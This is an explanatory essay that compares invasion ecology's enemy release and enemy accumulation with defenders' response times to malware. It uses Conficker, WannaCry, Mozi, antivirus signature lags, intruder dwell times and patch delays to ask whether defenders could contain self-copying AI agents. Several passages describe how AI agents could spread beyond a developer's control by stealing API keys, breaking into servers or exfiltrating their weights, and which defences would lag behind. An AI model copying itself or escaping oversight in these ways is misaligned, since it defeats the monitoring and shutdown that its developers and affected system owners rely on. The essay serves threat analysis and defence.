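# How fast defenders respond to malware, and whether that is fast enough to check self-copying AI

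## Enemy accumulation in ecology and its counterparts in computer security

A species that people carry to a new continent usually leaves many of its predators, parasites and diseases behind. Ecologists call the resulting advantage enemy release. Over the following decades or centuries, the species may gain new enemies, as some follow it from its old home and some local species learn or evolve to feed on it. This is called enemy accumulation, and it may cause an invader that multiplies freely at first to decline later.

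The same sequence could occur with self-copying AI, meaning an AI agent that can set up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on another machine, where the copy can do the same. Antivirus companies, network administrators and software makers already respond to new threats, but they need time to do it. The response lag is the time between a threat's appearance and a defensive action taking effect. Whether defenders could act as the late-arriving enemies depends on how this lag compares with the time a copy needs to make another copy.

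Ecologists have tested their version of the idea for decades, and the results are a good deal less tidy than the idea.

### Release, accumulation and the bust that may follow

*Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?* (Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues, 2004) states the hypothesis as a link between the abundance or impact of some introduced species and the scarcity of their natural enemies in the new range. Losing an enemy improves survival and breeding at once if that enemy had been keeping the species' numbers down. A species that already defended itself well gains only by putting fewer resources into defence, which takes longer and may help little. Colautti and colleagues also point out that every introduced species loses enemies on the way, including the many that never become a nuisance, so a scarcity of enemies cannot by itself explain why only some spread widely.

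The rise and fall that people associate with invasions is called boom-bust. Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, define it as a population's rapid rise from a low or zero level to a high one, followed by a drop to a substantially lower level, possibly zero, where it stays. Enemy release followed by enemy accumulation is probably the most common explanation. Among many other explanations, the invader may spoil its own soil, a later invader may push it out, an inbred population may meet a disease it cannot survive, or people may poison it. Ecologists disagree about how often busts happen. Some call spontaneous crashes a minor phenomenon, while others think they may be quite common.

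Measurement is part of the problem, because researchers usually calculate a bust by subtracting a later low count from the highest count. When Strayer and colleagues applied this method to simulated populations, they often detected busts they had not programmed, since in noisy data a lower value will follow almost any peak. A recorded decline is therefore weak evidence of a real bust, and even weaker evidence that enemies caused it.

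### How quickly enemies gather

Some of the longest records come from plants. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues studied 124 plant species native to Europe that now grow wild in the United States (*Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*, 2010). For each species, they counted the viruses and the rust, smut and powdery mildew fungi recorded in Europe and, separately, in the United States, and looked up when the plant had reached North America. They fitted statistical models relating the American count to the time since arrival, the size of the plant's American range, its use in farming and three biological traits. They also corrected for how much scientists had written about each plant, because a well-studied plant has a longer list of known diseases.

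Plants that arrived 400 years ago carried about six times as many pathogen species as plants that arrived 40 years ago. But the oldest arrivals, introduced 403 years ago, had 60% fewer recorded pathogens than they have in Europe, and the counts showed no sign of levelling off. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the gap may close in roughly a thousand years. They call this accumulation slow compared with most ecological processes and with the population growth of many introduced plants.

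Range had a stronger influence than time. By the models' estimates, plants with the largest American ranges had 21 times as many pathogens as those with the smallest. Plants with a history in farming had over five times as many as the rest, while biological traits explained little. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the effects of time, range and farming to contact, because a plant that grows in more places, in denser stands and for longer is exposed to more pathogens. The data are correlations, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, spreading itself brings a plant more enemies, which matters for the comparison with computers.

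In *Temporary enemy release*, a conference abstract, Duncan, Sikes and colleagues (2014) used more than 13,000 New Zealand records of fungi on over 1,000 introduced plant species. Among the 59 plants with at least 15 recorded fungi, new exotic fungi arrived at rates from one every twenty years to more than one a year. They also estimate that about 200 species of exotic fungi are already in the country unnoticed. They conclude that introduced plants have only a limited window in which to escape their enemies.

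Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, measured damage instead of counting species, and found no such window. They estimated the share of leaf lost to herbivores on 16 plant species at five sites in Europe, where the plants are native, and seven in Australia, where they are not. Across 11,600 estimates, damage in Europe was 6.55 times the Australian level. The difference was not clearly related to how long ago a plant was introduced (p = 0.13, too weak to separate from chance). With only 16 species, the study could have missed a moderate trend, and it included no recent arrivals, since all the plants had been in Australia for about 120 to 220 years. Still, a more than sixfold difference after over a century is hard to reconcile with the idea that enemies reliably catch up.

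Xirocostas and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results. A meta-analysis by Hawkes (2007) found strong release from enemies in plants that had arrived within the last 50 years, and damage close to native-range levels in plants established for 50 to 200 years. Carpenter and Cappuccino (2005) found no effect of time since arrival across 35 species.

Schultheis, Berardi and Lau (2015), in *No release for the wicked*, found evidence for enemy accumulation, though the title may suggest otherwise. They planted 61 species side by side in common gardens and used three years of data on damage by insects and browsing mammals. Damage increased with the time since a species' introduction and with the size of its range, as accumulation predicts. But they reject the claim that a lack of enemies makes a species invasive, because the invasive plants in their gardens suffered more insect damage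 than either the native plants or the harmless newcomers.

Invaders do seem to accumulate enemies in many cases, but I don't think this evidence establishes a law. The accumulation follows no fixed schedule, and an invader can thrive while it happens.

### Many enemies, little harm

The number of enemies is also a poor measure of their effect on a population. Mitchell and colleagues note that their own data cover which pathogens are present in a region but not how they affect the plants. Colautti and colleagues reviewed 25 tests of the enemy release hypothesis and found the same gap between the number of enemies and their effect. Studies comparing a species in its native and introduced ranges mostly found fewer enemies in the introduced range. Studies comparing introduced and native species in the same place gave the hypothesis much less support. The introduced species suffered less in only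 four of 13 of these studies, and more in another four. European beachgrass, one of the plants in the review, had fewer harmful soil worms in its new range, but sterilising the soil did not improve its germination, survival or growth.

Zebra mussels, small freshwater shellfish that invaded North America, can maintain their numbers even when far more of them die each year. In the Hudson River, their yearly death rate rose from 46% to over 99% during the first twenty years of the invasion, partly because blue crabs were eating more of them. Strayer and colleagues report that the number of mussels did not change, as enough young ones settled each year to replace the dead. At Long Point Bay in Ontario, however, ducks cut the mass of zebra mussels and a related species by 83%. *Understanding the long-term effects of species invasions*, by Strayer, Eviner and colleagues, describes how the ducks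 discovered the mussels and increased their use of the bay from 43,200 waterfowl-days in 1986, before the mussels came, to 3.6 million in 1997.

By the end of those twenty years, nearly all the mussels in the Hudson were dying each year, some of them eaten by crabs, yet their number had not fallen. For anything that copies itself quickly, a removal rate means little without the replacement rate. This is why epidemiologists use the reproduction number, which here is the average number of new copies one copy produces before it is removed.

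### Terms from computer security

Malware is software written to do harm on other people's computers, for instance by stealing data, demanding a ransom or taking control of the machine. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without a person's help. Worms often get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an attacker do what the software should forbid, such as running commands without a password. An exploit is code or a series of steps that takes advantage of such a flaw.

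A patch is a fix for a software vulnerability. Patch release is when the software's maker publishes the fix, and patch adoption is when the owners of affected machines install it. Adoption can come long after release, and a machine stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch, however quickly the maker released it.

A signature is a stored pattern, such as a sequence of bytes in a file, that security software uses to recognise known malware. Somebody has to obtain and examine a sample of the malware before a signature can exist.

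Defenders' progress through a large number of machines is often expressed as a half-life, the time in which owners patch half of the vulnerable machines or clean half of the infected ones. If they keep up a constant rate, the number still open after a time *t* is

N(t) = N(0) × (1/2)^(t/h)

where *h* is the half-life. Take an invented case of 10,000 vulnerable machines and a half-life of 30 days. After 30 days 5,000 remain open, after 60 days 2,500, after 90 days 1,250. Getting down to 100 machines takes about 6.6 half-lives, or roughly 200 days. On any given day owners patch only about 2.3% of the machines that are still open. A half-life of a month sounds brisk, yet a worm that goes looking for victims on day 90 still finds one machine in eight.

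### Predation, habitat and dispersal

Defenders can act against a spreading program in several ways, each resembling a different thing that can happen to an invading species.

| Defence | Ecological counterpart | Effect on copies already running | Effect on new copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a running copy (deleting it, shutting down the machine, cancelling the stolen account) | Predation | Their number falls | Fewer copies remain to make them |
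| Patching the flaw that lets the program in | Loss of habitat | None | Fewer machines are open to them |
| Filtering network traffic | A barrier to dispersal | They keep running where they are | Fewer reach another machine |

Patching and filtering may stop the population of copies from growing, but neither removes the copies that already exist. Installing a patch on an infected machine closes the hole but leaves the copy in place. A traffic filter confines a copy, which can resume its activity if somebody later lifts the filter. Even if growth stops, the population shrinks only as fast as defenders find and remove the remaining copies.

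A self-copying AI agent has a smaller habitat than an ordinary worm does, even before anyone patches a flaw. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as the deployment of a complete, working replica, with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the application code and the software environment that runs them. A worm can be small enough to run on a cheap home router, but a capable AI model needs far more memory and processing power, so many machines with an open flaw can't host it.

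But an agent may not need a flaw. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists several ways AI agents could multiply. They could steal API keys, the credentials that give a program access to a paid service, and run more agents on someone else's account. They could break into computers and install a model whose weights anyone can download, or send their own weights out of the developer's systems and start copies elsewhere. Patches don't stop an agent from using a stolen key. The owner or the provider has to notice the theft and cancel the key. This response belongs with predation in the table.

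Enemy release also has a counterpart in computer security. A developer can monitor, restrict and switch off a model that runs on the developer's own machines. A copy on a hijacked server escapes those controls, much as a plant moved to a new region escapes its parasites. The copy still has enemies in the server's owner and the network's administrators.

The ecological studies are a poor source of encouragement in one respect. Computer defence is deliberate, so it most closely resembles biological control, in which people release an invader's predators or diseases on purpose. Strayer and colleagues warn that when people have suppressed an outbreak, its collapse is no evidence that the invader would have declined without them. The record of biological control is also mixed. Xirocostas and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which control agents reduced the mass and reproduction of weeds by over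 80%, but Colautti and colleagues put the share of agents that fail to control their target at roughly 40 to 80%, despite careful screening beforehand.

### Enemies already present and enemies that come later

Ecologists distinguish generalist enemies, which attack many species, from specialists, which depend on one or a few. A generalist may attack a newcomer as soon as it meets one, but a specialist has to arrive from the invader's old range or evolve in the new one. An invasive balloon vine reached the Australian soapberry bug's territory around 1965, and Strayer, Eviner and colleagues report that the bugs living on the vine have since evolved longer beaks, which damage its seeds more effectively than short beaks do.

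Standing defences are computer security's counterpart to generalist enemies in ecology. A firewall blocks any connection that its rules do not allow, whoever attempts it. Passwords, restrictions on what a program may do, alarms for unusual behaviour and spending limits on a cloud account work the same way. These defences have no response lag because nobody has to know about a particular threat beforehand. However, a filter strict enough to stop every unfamiliar program also stops legitimate ones, so owners loosen it.

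Signatures and patches correspond to specialist enemies in ecology. Defenders can produce them only after learning of the particular malware or flaw, and every step from that discovery to the last protected machine adds to the lag. Both may also stop working when the malware changes.

Standing defences may well prevent a boom, but because they are there from the start, they cannot by themselves produce a boom followed by a bust. A spreading program has already got past the defences on every machine it occupies, so any later decline has to come from something new, such as a signature, a patch, a stricter rule, or a person who has worked out what to look for. The argument from enemy accumulation therefore depends mainly on the slower defences.

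The centuries in Mitchell and colleagues' plant data can't be used to estimate how slowly defenders respond to malware. A fungus has to travel to each new host and grow there, whereas a malware signature, once an analyst has written it, can go out to every subscribed machine in the next update. Their comparison between the rate at which enemies gather and the rate at which the invader grows still applies to computing, and self-copying software may both gather enemies and grow quickly.

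### Where the argument comes from

A brief search of the literature up to October 2026 found no author who makes this version of the argument that accumulating enemies would check self-copying AI. The argument is reconstructed from invasion ecology and related work on AI.

Some of that work draws on evolutionary biology. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask under what conditions AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from the open environment. TechRadar's headline on the paper compared such AI to an invasive species. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers propose absolute human control over the reproduction of AI systems, which would prevent the invasion instead of waiting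 for enemies to contain it.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered that evolvable AI is so far "domesticated, not feral". He accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thinks the paper overstates how near it is. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) points to experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves, in one case by exploiting vulnerabilities in the host machines, and appeals to the precautionary principle. It does not discuss whether such AI might accumulate enemies later.

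Crawley and Tanaka come closest, because they write down a growth equation for a population of AI agents:

τ dN/dt = N [κ p(N) − μ]

In the model, *N* agents are active, and an attempt to add more takes an average time τ. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a success adds κ new agents for each existing one. During the same interval, a fraction μ of the agents is lost, for instance because someone detects them or shuts them down. Agents that work together are better at breaking in, so *p* rises with *N*. This creates a threshold size below which a population dies out and above which it grows. In the paper's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to maintain its numbers, so it dies out, while a group of more than about 463 grows. The paper presents this as a toy theory and does not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold.

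Removal raises μ in this equation, while patching and filtering lower *p*. Crawley and Tanaka keep μ constant however large or old the population becomes, though they suggest letting it vary with population size as an extension. Enemy accumulation would make μ rise over time, and the example gives an idea of how much harder a delay would make the defenders' task. If κ is 1, defenders facing 16 agents need to remove just over 10% of them in each interval to make the group shrink. If they start when the group has reached 1,000, its success rate by the same formula is about 22%, and they have to remove more than twice as large a share of a far larger population.

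## Detecting malware and removing running copies

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, defenders who started late had to remove a larger share of a larger population of AI agents. It is hard to give one number for how late real defenders start, because people use "detected" for several different events. Malware first appears on someone's machine, and later a defender recognises it. A signature then has to reach most users of security software, and after that someone still has to remove the malware from the machines it already occupies. Months or years can pass between one event and the next.

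The Windows worm Conficker is a good case for separating detection from removal, because researchers have dated both the start and the end of its history. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched for the earliest attacks on the flaw Conficker used. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, followed the infected machines for almost six years.

| Date | Event |
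|---|---|
| 5 February 2008 | A file that exploits the flaw reaches a user's machine, unnoticed |
| 23 October 2008 | The flaw becomes public, and Microsoft patches it |
| November 2008 | Defenders first detect the worm |
| January 2009 | A third of all machines still lack the patch |
| Late January 2009 | Microsoft, antivirus companies and others form a working group against the worm |
| Around the end of 2010 | Infections peak in most countries |
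| 2014 | Nearly a million machines still carry the worm |

The February 2008 file may not have been Conficker, since Bilge and Dumitras link five worms to this flaw. Either way, the flaw was open to attack for more than eight months before it became public. Defenders then recognised Conficker within weeks but took far longer to remove it.

### Attacks on flaws that nobody has reported

A zero-day attack uses a flaw that nobody has yet made public. The software's maker can't patch it, and antivirus companies have no signature for the attack. Nobody can count these attacks while they are happening, so Bilge and Dumitras reconstructed them from old records.

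Bilge and Dumitras worked at Symantec, an antivirus company that collected data from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share it. From February 2008, these machines reported every program they downloaded, harmless or not, with a fingerprint of the file. For each flaw that had since become public, Bilge and Dumitras looked up the malicious files Symantec's products had linked to it, then searched the old reports for those files' fingerprints. If one of the files had reached a machine before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack and could date its start.

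They found 18 flaws that attackers had used in this way. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to zero-day attacks. The time from the first download to public disclosure ranged from 19 days to about 30 months, with a median of eight months and a mean of 312 days.

These figures are lower bounds. For two of the flaws, the first recorded download was in February 2008, when the records begin, so the attacks may well have started earlier. The method missed 24 of the 31 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had listed for the same years, in some cases because the attack came through a website or a document instead of a program. The study also could not include flaws that nobody had disclosed by 2012, however long attackers had been using them.

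Section 1's plants gained more enemies as their ranges grew, but the data on these 18 flaws don't support the idea that wide spread alone gets an attack discovered quickly. Attacks using 15 of the flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. Attacks using the other three reached about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million machines before disclosure, and lasted roughly 10, 9 and 29 months respectively. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and the reports show only that a file arrived on a machine, not that it ran.

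Symantec had a record of each of these files from the day of its first recorded download, but it had no reason to pick that file out from some 300 million others. Collecting more data does not by itself shorten the detection lag, because a person or program still has to recognise what the data contain.

### From a captured sample to a signature

Once defenders have a sample of malware, antivirus companies still need time to write a signature for it. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) measured this lag for 7,220 samples that the security company Arbor Networks collected from November 2006 to November 2007, using decoy machines, spam traps and programs that visited suspicious websites. Oberheide and his colleagues searched a year of weekly signature files from one antivirus company, McAfee, for the first file that recognised each sample. The average lag was about 48 days, and the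 median was 40.

This measurement runs from when Arbor captured the sample, which may be some time after the malware first appeared, to when a suitable signature existed. It excludes the time a customer's machine takes to download the signature and the time needed to remove any malware already running.

The average also leaves out the worst cases, because it covers only the 5,147 of 7,220 samples that had a detection date. Half of those 5,147 had a signature within 40 days, but that is only about 36% of all the samples. If the other 2,073 had each taken 180 days, a figure chosen only for illustration, the mean would rise from 48 days to about 86. If some of them never got a signature, there is no meaningful mean.

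A plain average of completed detection lags will always be too short, because researchers can measure a delay only after it has ended. No study can fully avoid this bias, and samples from the last weeks of a study make it worse. A file that Arbor captured ten days before the end could contribute a lag of at most ten days, or no lag at all if it was still undetected. Researchers can correct for this in part by recording the lag of an undetected sample as at least as long as the time they observed it.

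The usual wait may be shorter than 48 days. In a separate test, Oberheide and colleagues ran ten antivirus products, with signatures from the day after the collection ended, on samples of different ages. McAfee's product already recognised 53.9% of the samples less than a week old. This is hard to reconcile with a median wait of 40 days, unless the wait applies mainly to files that McAfee did not recognise at first. Many new files may match an existing signature at once, while the rest wait for weeks.

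Among the other products, Avast recognised 39.6% of the samples under a week old, while Kaspersky and BitDefender each recognised 78.5%. On average, a single product detected 82% of the whole year's samples but only 52% of those from the last day. An average lag doesn't show this variation, which matters a great deal for a program that copies itself. The program may never start on a protected machine if an existing signature matches it, but if none does, it has weeks before it is detected.

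The 48-day figure is a poor guide to the speed of antivirus products in 2026, because the samples are almost twenty years old and Oberheide and colleagues used signature files a week apart. It is more useful for showing what makes up a signature lag and which parts engineers could shorten.

### Why checking files in one place is faster

Oberheide and colleagues took the measurement to argue for a different kind of antivirus software. Traditionally, each machine keeps its own list of signatures. When the antivirus company publishes a new signature, each machine has to download it before the signature can protect it. A machine that is switched off, or whose owner has let the subscription lapse, keeps the old list.

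CloudAV, a system built at the University of Michigan, moved malware detection from individual computers to a central service. A small program on each computer stops a new file before it opens and computes its fingerprint. The program compares this with the fingerprints of files it has already checked and, if none match, queries the service. If the service has no record of the file either, the computer sends it the whole file. The service then scans the file with ten antivirus products and two programs that monitor its behavior. It sends back a decision on whether to open the file and stores that decision for every other computer.

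This removes the last step of the signature lag, because once the central service has a new signature, every connected machine benefits from it the next time it queries the service. This adds little overhead, since most machines run the same programs. In a campus computer lab, people started about 20,500 programs a day, but only 217 were distinct, so the service could answer over 99.8% of requests from memory. A detection engine took about 1.3 seconds on average to examine a new file.

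Using several products together helps too, because one may detect malware that another misses. The figures below are averages over all possible combinations of the ten products.

| Products used together | Detected, samples up to 3 months old | Up to 1 month old | Up to 1 week old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 87.7% | 81.0% | 77.6% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 90.9% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

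With all ten products, CloudAV recognised 88% of the samples from the last day, compared with 52% for a single product. There was no wait for a signature for the extra files, because at least one of the ten companies had already written one that matched. But CloudAV could not make any company write a signature sooner. None of the ten products recognised the remaining 12%, so those samples are the right comparison for a really new kind of self-copying program.

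CloudAV also kept the files it had examined and a record of which computers had run them. When one of the ten companies later learned to recognise a file, the service could examine its archive again and list the machines that had run the file in the meantime. Oberheide and colleagues call this retrospective detection. It comes too late to prevent infections in the first few weeks, but it shows the administrator where the running copies are, which a signature alone does not. It could help a lot against malware that has switched off a machine's antivirus software, because the record is kept elsewhere.

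Staff may still have to investigate an alarm before deciding how to respond. During the trial, several of the ten products raised an alarm about a tool for controlling computers remotely, which both intruders and administrators use. The staff looked up who had started it, on which machine and what it had done next, and concluded that the user was one of their own administrators. In another case, the products flagged malware presented as a serial-number generator for a computer game, which the McAfee software on the same machine had let through. Both alarms came within seconds of the file's arrival or not much later, but someone then had to investigate each one. Where defenders require this step, the response time also depends on staff working hours.

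A central service has other limits. A laptop can't use it without a connection, and some organisations, such as law firms, may not want to send their files to an outside computer. The service also examines only files, so it is little help against an agent that runs on a stolen cloud account. The closest available measurements for that kind of misuse concern human intruders.

### How long intruders stay inside a network

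Companies that investigate break-ins measure dwell time, the time an intruder is inside a network before being detected. The best-known figure comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, whose *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025. According to the security-news site Fixed Intel, the median was 146 days in 2015, 10 days in 2023 and 11 days in 2024. The long improvement has therefore at least paused.

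The 14-day figure covers only targeted attacks that Mandiant's own consultants investigated during 2025. It excludes home computers infected by a worm. It also excludes break-ins that nobody ever found and, as with McAfee's signatures, the missing cases would make the figure longer.

How victims learn of a break-in also affects the median dwell time. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outsider told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock an organisation's data and demand money, the attacker told them in 44%. Dwell times in those cases are short because the criminals wanted to be paid, so they are not evidence of good detection. A self-copying program that sought no payment would have no reason to announce itself.

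The slower cases may therefore be the better comparison. Mandiant found a median dwell time of 122 days for espionage, and the same for North Korean workers who take remote jobs to gain access to companies. Dwell time averaged 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a piece of espionage malware. Many organisations keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they have deleted the records of how it got in and where it went first. Those are the records a defender would need most against a program that copies itself, because any copy the defender misses can start the spread again.

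Defenders may not have become slower between 2024 and 2025, although the median time to discover a break-in rose from 11 to 14 days. Mandiant attributes the rise to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the groups it observed, which would lengthen the median even if every type of case took as long to discover as before. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, instead says the rise probably reflects more sophisticated attackers. The change in the mix of cases seems the safer explanation, especially as organisations themselves discovered 52% of break-ins in 2025, up from 43% in 2024.

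Some parts of an attack have become much faster. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another using the access. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Defenders can no longer count on having most of a working day between the first alarm and serious damage, so Mandiant advises companies to treat even minor alarms as urgent.

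These numbers also describe attacks that people planned and ran. Mandiant reports that attackers were using AI to write malware and research their victims, but it does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches. It is unclear whether defenders would notice an AI agent sooner or later than a human intruder. An agent that runs a large model on somebody else's hardware uses a lot of computing power, and the owner may notice the bill or the slow machine. But the agent doesn't sleep, and it can do in an hour what takes a person several days.

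Dwell time ends when somebody detects the intruder, and removal starts only then. It is also measured for a whole organisation, where one intruder may control dozens of machines. The 14 days therefore don't measure the average lifetime of one running copy.

### Conficker's long tail

Removal is hard to measure because infected machines are scattered among millions of owners. Conficker was easier to track because each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web addresses a day, later many more, to get instructions. The worm's makers needed to own only one of those addresses to send them. Defenders worked out how the worm generated the list, and the working group took control of the addresses or blocked them. Servers at the captured addresses, known as a sinkhole, then recorded every machine that contacted them.

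Asghari and colleagues analysed these records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted the different internet addresses that appeared in the logs each hour. A weekly count would have made Germany look far worse than it was, because a home connection there usually got a new address every 24 hours, while one in the Netherlands could keep the same address for months. The hourly count includes only the machines that connected in that hour, but it is good enough for measuring how fast the number of infected machines rises or falls.

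In each country, infections grew, levelled off and then declined by a roughly constant percentage each week, so a half-life describes the decline well. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, giving a half-life of about 77 weeks. At this rate, infections take nearly ten years to fall to 1% of their peak. The annual decline ranged from about 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest.

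The curve shows the net change in infected machines, so it probably understates how quickly people cleaned them. Some companies had serious trouble with reinfection, and cleaning a machine does not lower the count if the worm then reinfects it. The net rate is still the right measure of whether defenders can shrink a population.

Some countries had set up national centres that collected data on infected machines, alerted internet providers and helped customers clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no clear difference between these countries and others in how fast Conficker infections declined (p = 0.54, so a difference of this size could easily be chance). With only seven such countries, the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on to the providers. The providers may have decided that a worm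 no one controlled was not worth the cost of telephoning customers.

Asghari and colleagues compared records of Conficker infections with those of GameoverZeus, a more dangerous piece of malware, over six weeks in late 2014. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus also appeared in the Conficker records. The true overlap may be smaller, because several machines can share an address and addresses can move between machines. A day-by-day comparison gave 6%. Even so, a machine that still has an old infection seems a likely place to find a new one.

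Removal was this slow even though the worm's makers had lost control of most of the infected machines and abandoned them. A patch and removal tools were available, and Microsoft delivered its own removal tool through automatic updates. But the worm had disabled those updates on infected machines, and most owners presumably didn't know that anything was wrong. Infected machines disappeared even more slowly than computers running Windows XP were replaced.

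Conficker also kept growing after defenders had cut it off from its makers. The sinkhole and the patches were in place in early 2009, but infections did not peak until around the end of 2010. The worm needed its makers for new instructions but could copy itself without them. A self-copying AI agent that can plan its own next steps would also be able to copy itself without whoever released it, so cutting that connection might prevent some harm without slowing its spread.

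The 77 weeks may not apply well to such an agent. Conficker ran on ordinary home computers and did little that their owners would notice. Owners of hardware that can run a capable AI model tend to watch how that hardware is used and who pays for it. An agent that was still causing damage would also attract more attention than an abandoned worm. Removal should therefore be faster, at least for the copies that defenders know about. But Asghari and colleagues worry about the infections that remain on machines no one looks after, and a model small enough to run on such machines could persist there too.

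### Two kill switches

Removal is sometimes very fast. On 12 May 2017 the worm WannaCry spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found an unregistered web address in its code and registered it the same day. Each copy of the worm tried to contact this address before doing anything else and shut down if it got an answer, so new copies stopped almost everywhere within hours of the start of the outbreak.

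Registering the address worked quickly because defenders didn't have to find any infected machines. But it was possible only because the worm's makers had written a check for that address into the program. It also didn't recover files that the worm had already encrypted or fix the underlying flaw on unpatched machines. WannaCry shows how fast defenders can respond when a program has a weak point shared by all its copies and somebody happens to find it, but not how often that will happen.

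Mozi, which infects routers, digital video recorders and similar devices, had a different kind of kill switch. It has no central server. Each infected device stores a copy of the malware, passes it on and keeps a list of other infected devices. In late 2023 somebody sent an update through this network that stopped the malware and replaced it with a harmless program. Nobody knows for certain who sent it, but people usually suspect Mozi's makers or the Chinese authorities. Many observers described the result as a complete takedown.

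*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, tested whether the kill switch had wiped out the infection. For ten months the researchers monitored unused internet addresses for devices trying to infect others, and for about four months they also asked infected devices for their lists of neighbours. Nearly two years after the kill switch, they still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Earlier studies had counted about 17,000 a day in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. The comparison is rough because the three studies used different methods and an internet address does not always correspond to one device, but the infected population was still within its earlier range.

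The kill switch removed the malware from a great many devices, but Mohammed and colleagues found that the devices still infected were spreading it through the same old flaws, without any sign of its makers. Plenty of devices with those flaws remained to be infected. If the number of infected devices is holding steady, new infections are replacing the losses and the reproduction number is about one.

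## From the discovery of a flaw to a released patch

Owners usually can't permanently fix flaws like the ones Mozi exploits until the software's maker releases a patch, so the time the maker takes is part of any response that relies on patching. That time is hard to measure because the maker may know about a flaw long before the public does.

### The work behind a patch

The process starts when somebody finds a flaw and reports it to the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code. They first triage the report, checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. A developer then finds the cause and writes a fix. Before releasing it, the maintainers run regression tests to make sure the fix hasn't broken something that used to work.

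Finders usually keep the details secret in the meantime, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. By the convention that the AI company Anthropic describes, they publish 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers finish early. The 45 days give owners time to install the patch before attackers can read about the flaw. A published flaw normally has a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

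In *Talos*, Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017) used bug reports for 21 flaws in open-source programs to look for the slowest step in patching. They counted the time up to the first attempted patch as triage, the time from the first attempt to the last as writing, and the rest as testing. In the eight cases where creating a patch took more than a day, writing took 89% of the time. Some of that time is testing, since a failed test may send the developer back for another attempt. Nine of the 21 flaws needed between two and six attempts. For one flaw in the file server ProFTPD, the fifth attempt came 96 days after the first, and a tester was still reporting a new bug near the end.

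The patches were short. In a larger sample from the same programs, patches averaged 54 lines of code in two files, so most of the effort probably went into understanding the flaw.

### How long makers take

Huang and colleagues measured the time from public disclosure to patch for that larger sample of about 130 flaws in five programs. Developers patched 43.4% of the flaws within 7 days and another 23.3% within 30 days, and the other 33.3% took longer. The average was 52 days, ranging from 9 for ProFTPD to 73 for the web proxy Squid. Li and Paxson studied 4,080 fixes for 3,094 flaws in the same year. According to *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), they found that 26.4% of the issues were still unpatched 30 days after disclosure.

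These figures are now out of date, and they cover only the wait after a flaw becomes public. Under coordinated disclosure, a patch should be ready before the public learns of the flaw, but often it isn't. Sridharkumar and colleagues also cite a study of 1,396 reports about Python packages, in which developers fixed 40.86% of the flaws only after disclosure.

*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger collection, with code changes up to late 2021. It matched 22,700 CVE numbers to the changes that mentioned them in 9,800 open-source projects. The median time to a fix was 34 days, and a flaw had a 20% chance of still being unfixed after 150 days. The study counts time from when the flaw first appears in public, either in the catalogue or in any project's code. If one project fixes a flaw and another copies the fix a month later, the second project's time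 is a month, even if copying it took an hour. The 34-day median therefore partly reflects how quickly fixes spread between projects. The study also leaves out fixes that took more than a year and those whose developers never mentioned the CVE number.

Sridharkumar and colleagues deliberately studied the slow cases. Of 20,951 flaws with a development record on the website GitHub, 15.4% left their first trace there at least a year before disclosure. In a sample of 94 such flaws, the median time to a patch was nine days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. The developers had often fixed the flaw quickly and told nobody, or had not recognised it as a security problem. Owners who don't know that an update fixes a security flaw have less reason to install it.

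Developers typically patch a confirmed security flaw in the Linux kernel within hours or days. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs everything from refrigerators to data centres. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) examined 6,464 kernel CVEs (publicly catalogued security flaws) and found that a flaw's severity was almost unrelated to how soon it was fixed. The age of the kernel version mattered more, with newer versions getting fixes sooner. A machine can therefore remain vulnerable because its kernel version has no patch, even though a patch exists for another version.

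None of these studies measures how long patches take now that AI models search for flaws, but the number of flaws waiting for attention has grown. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of newly published CVEs rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months.

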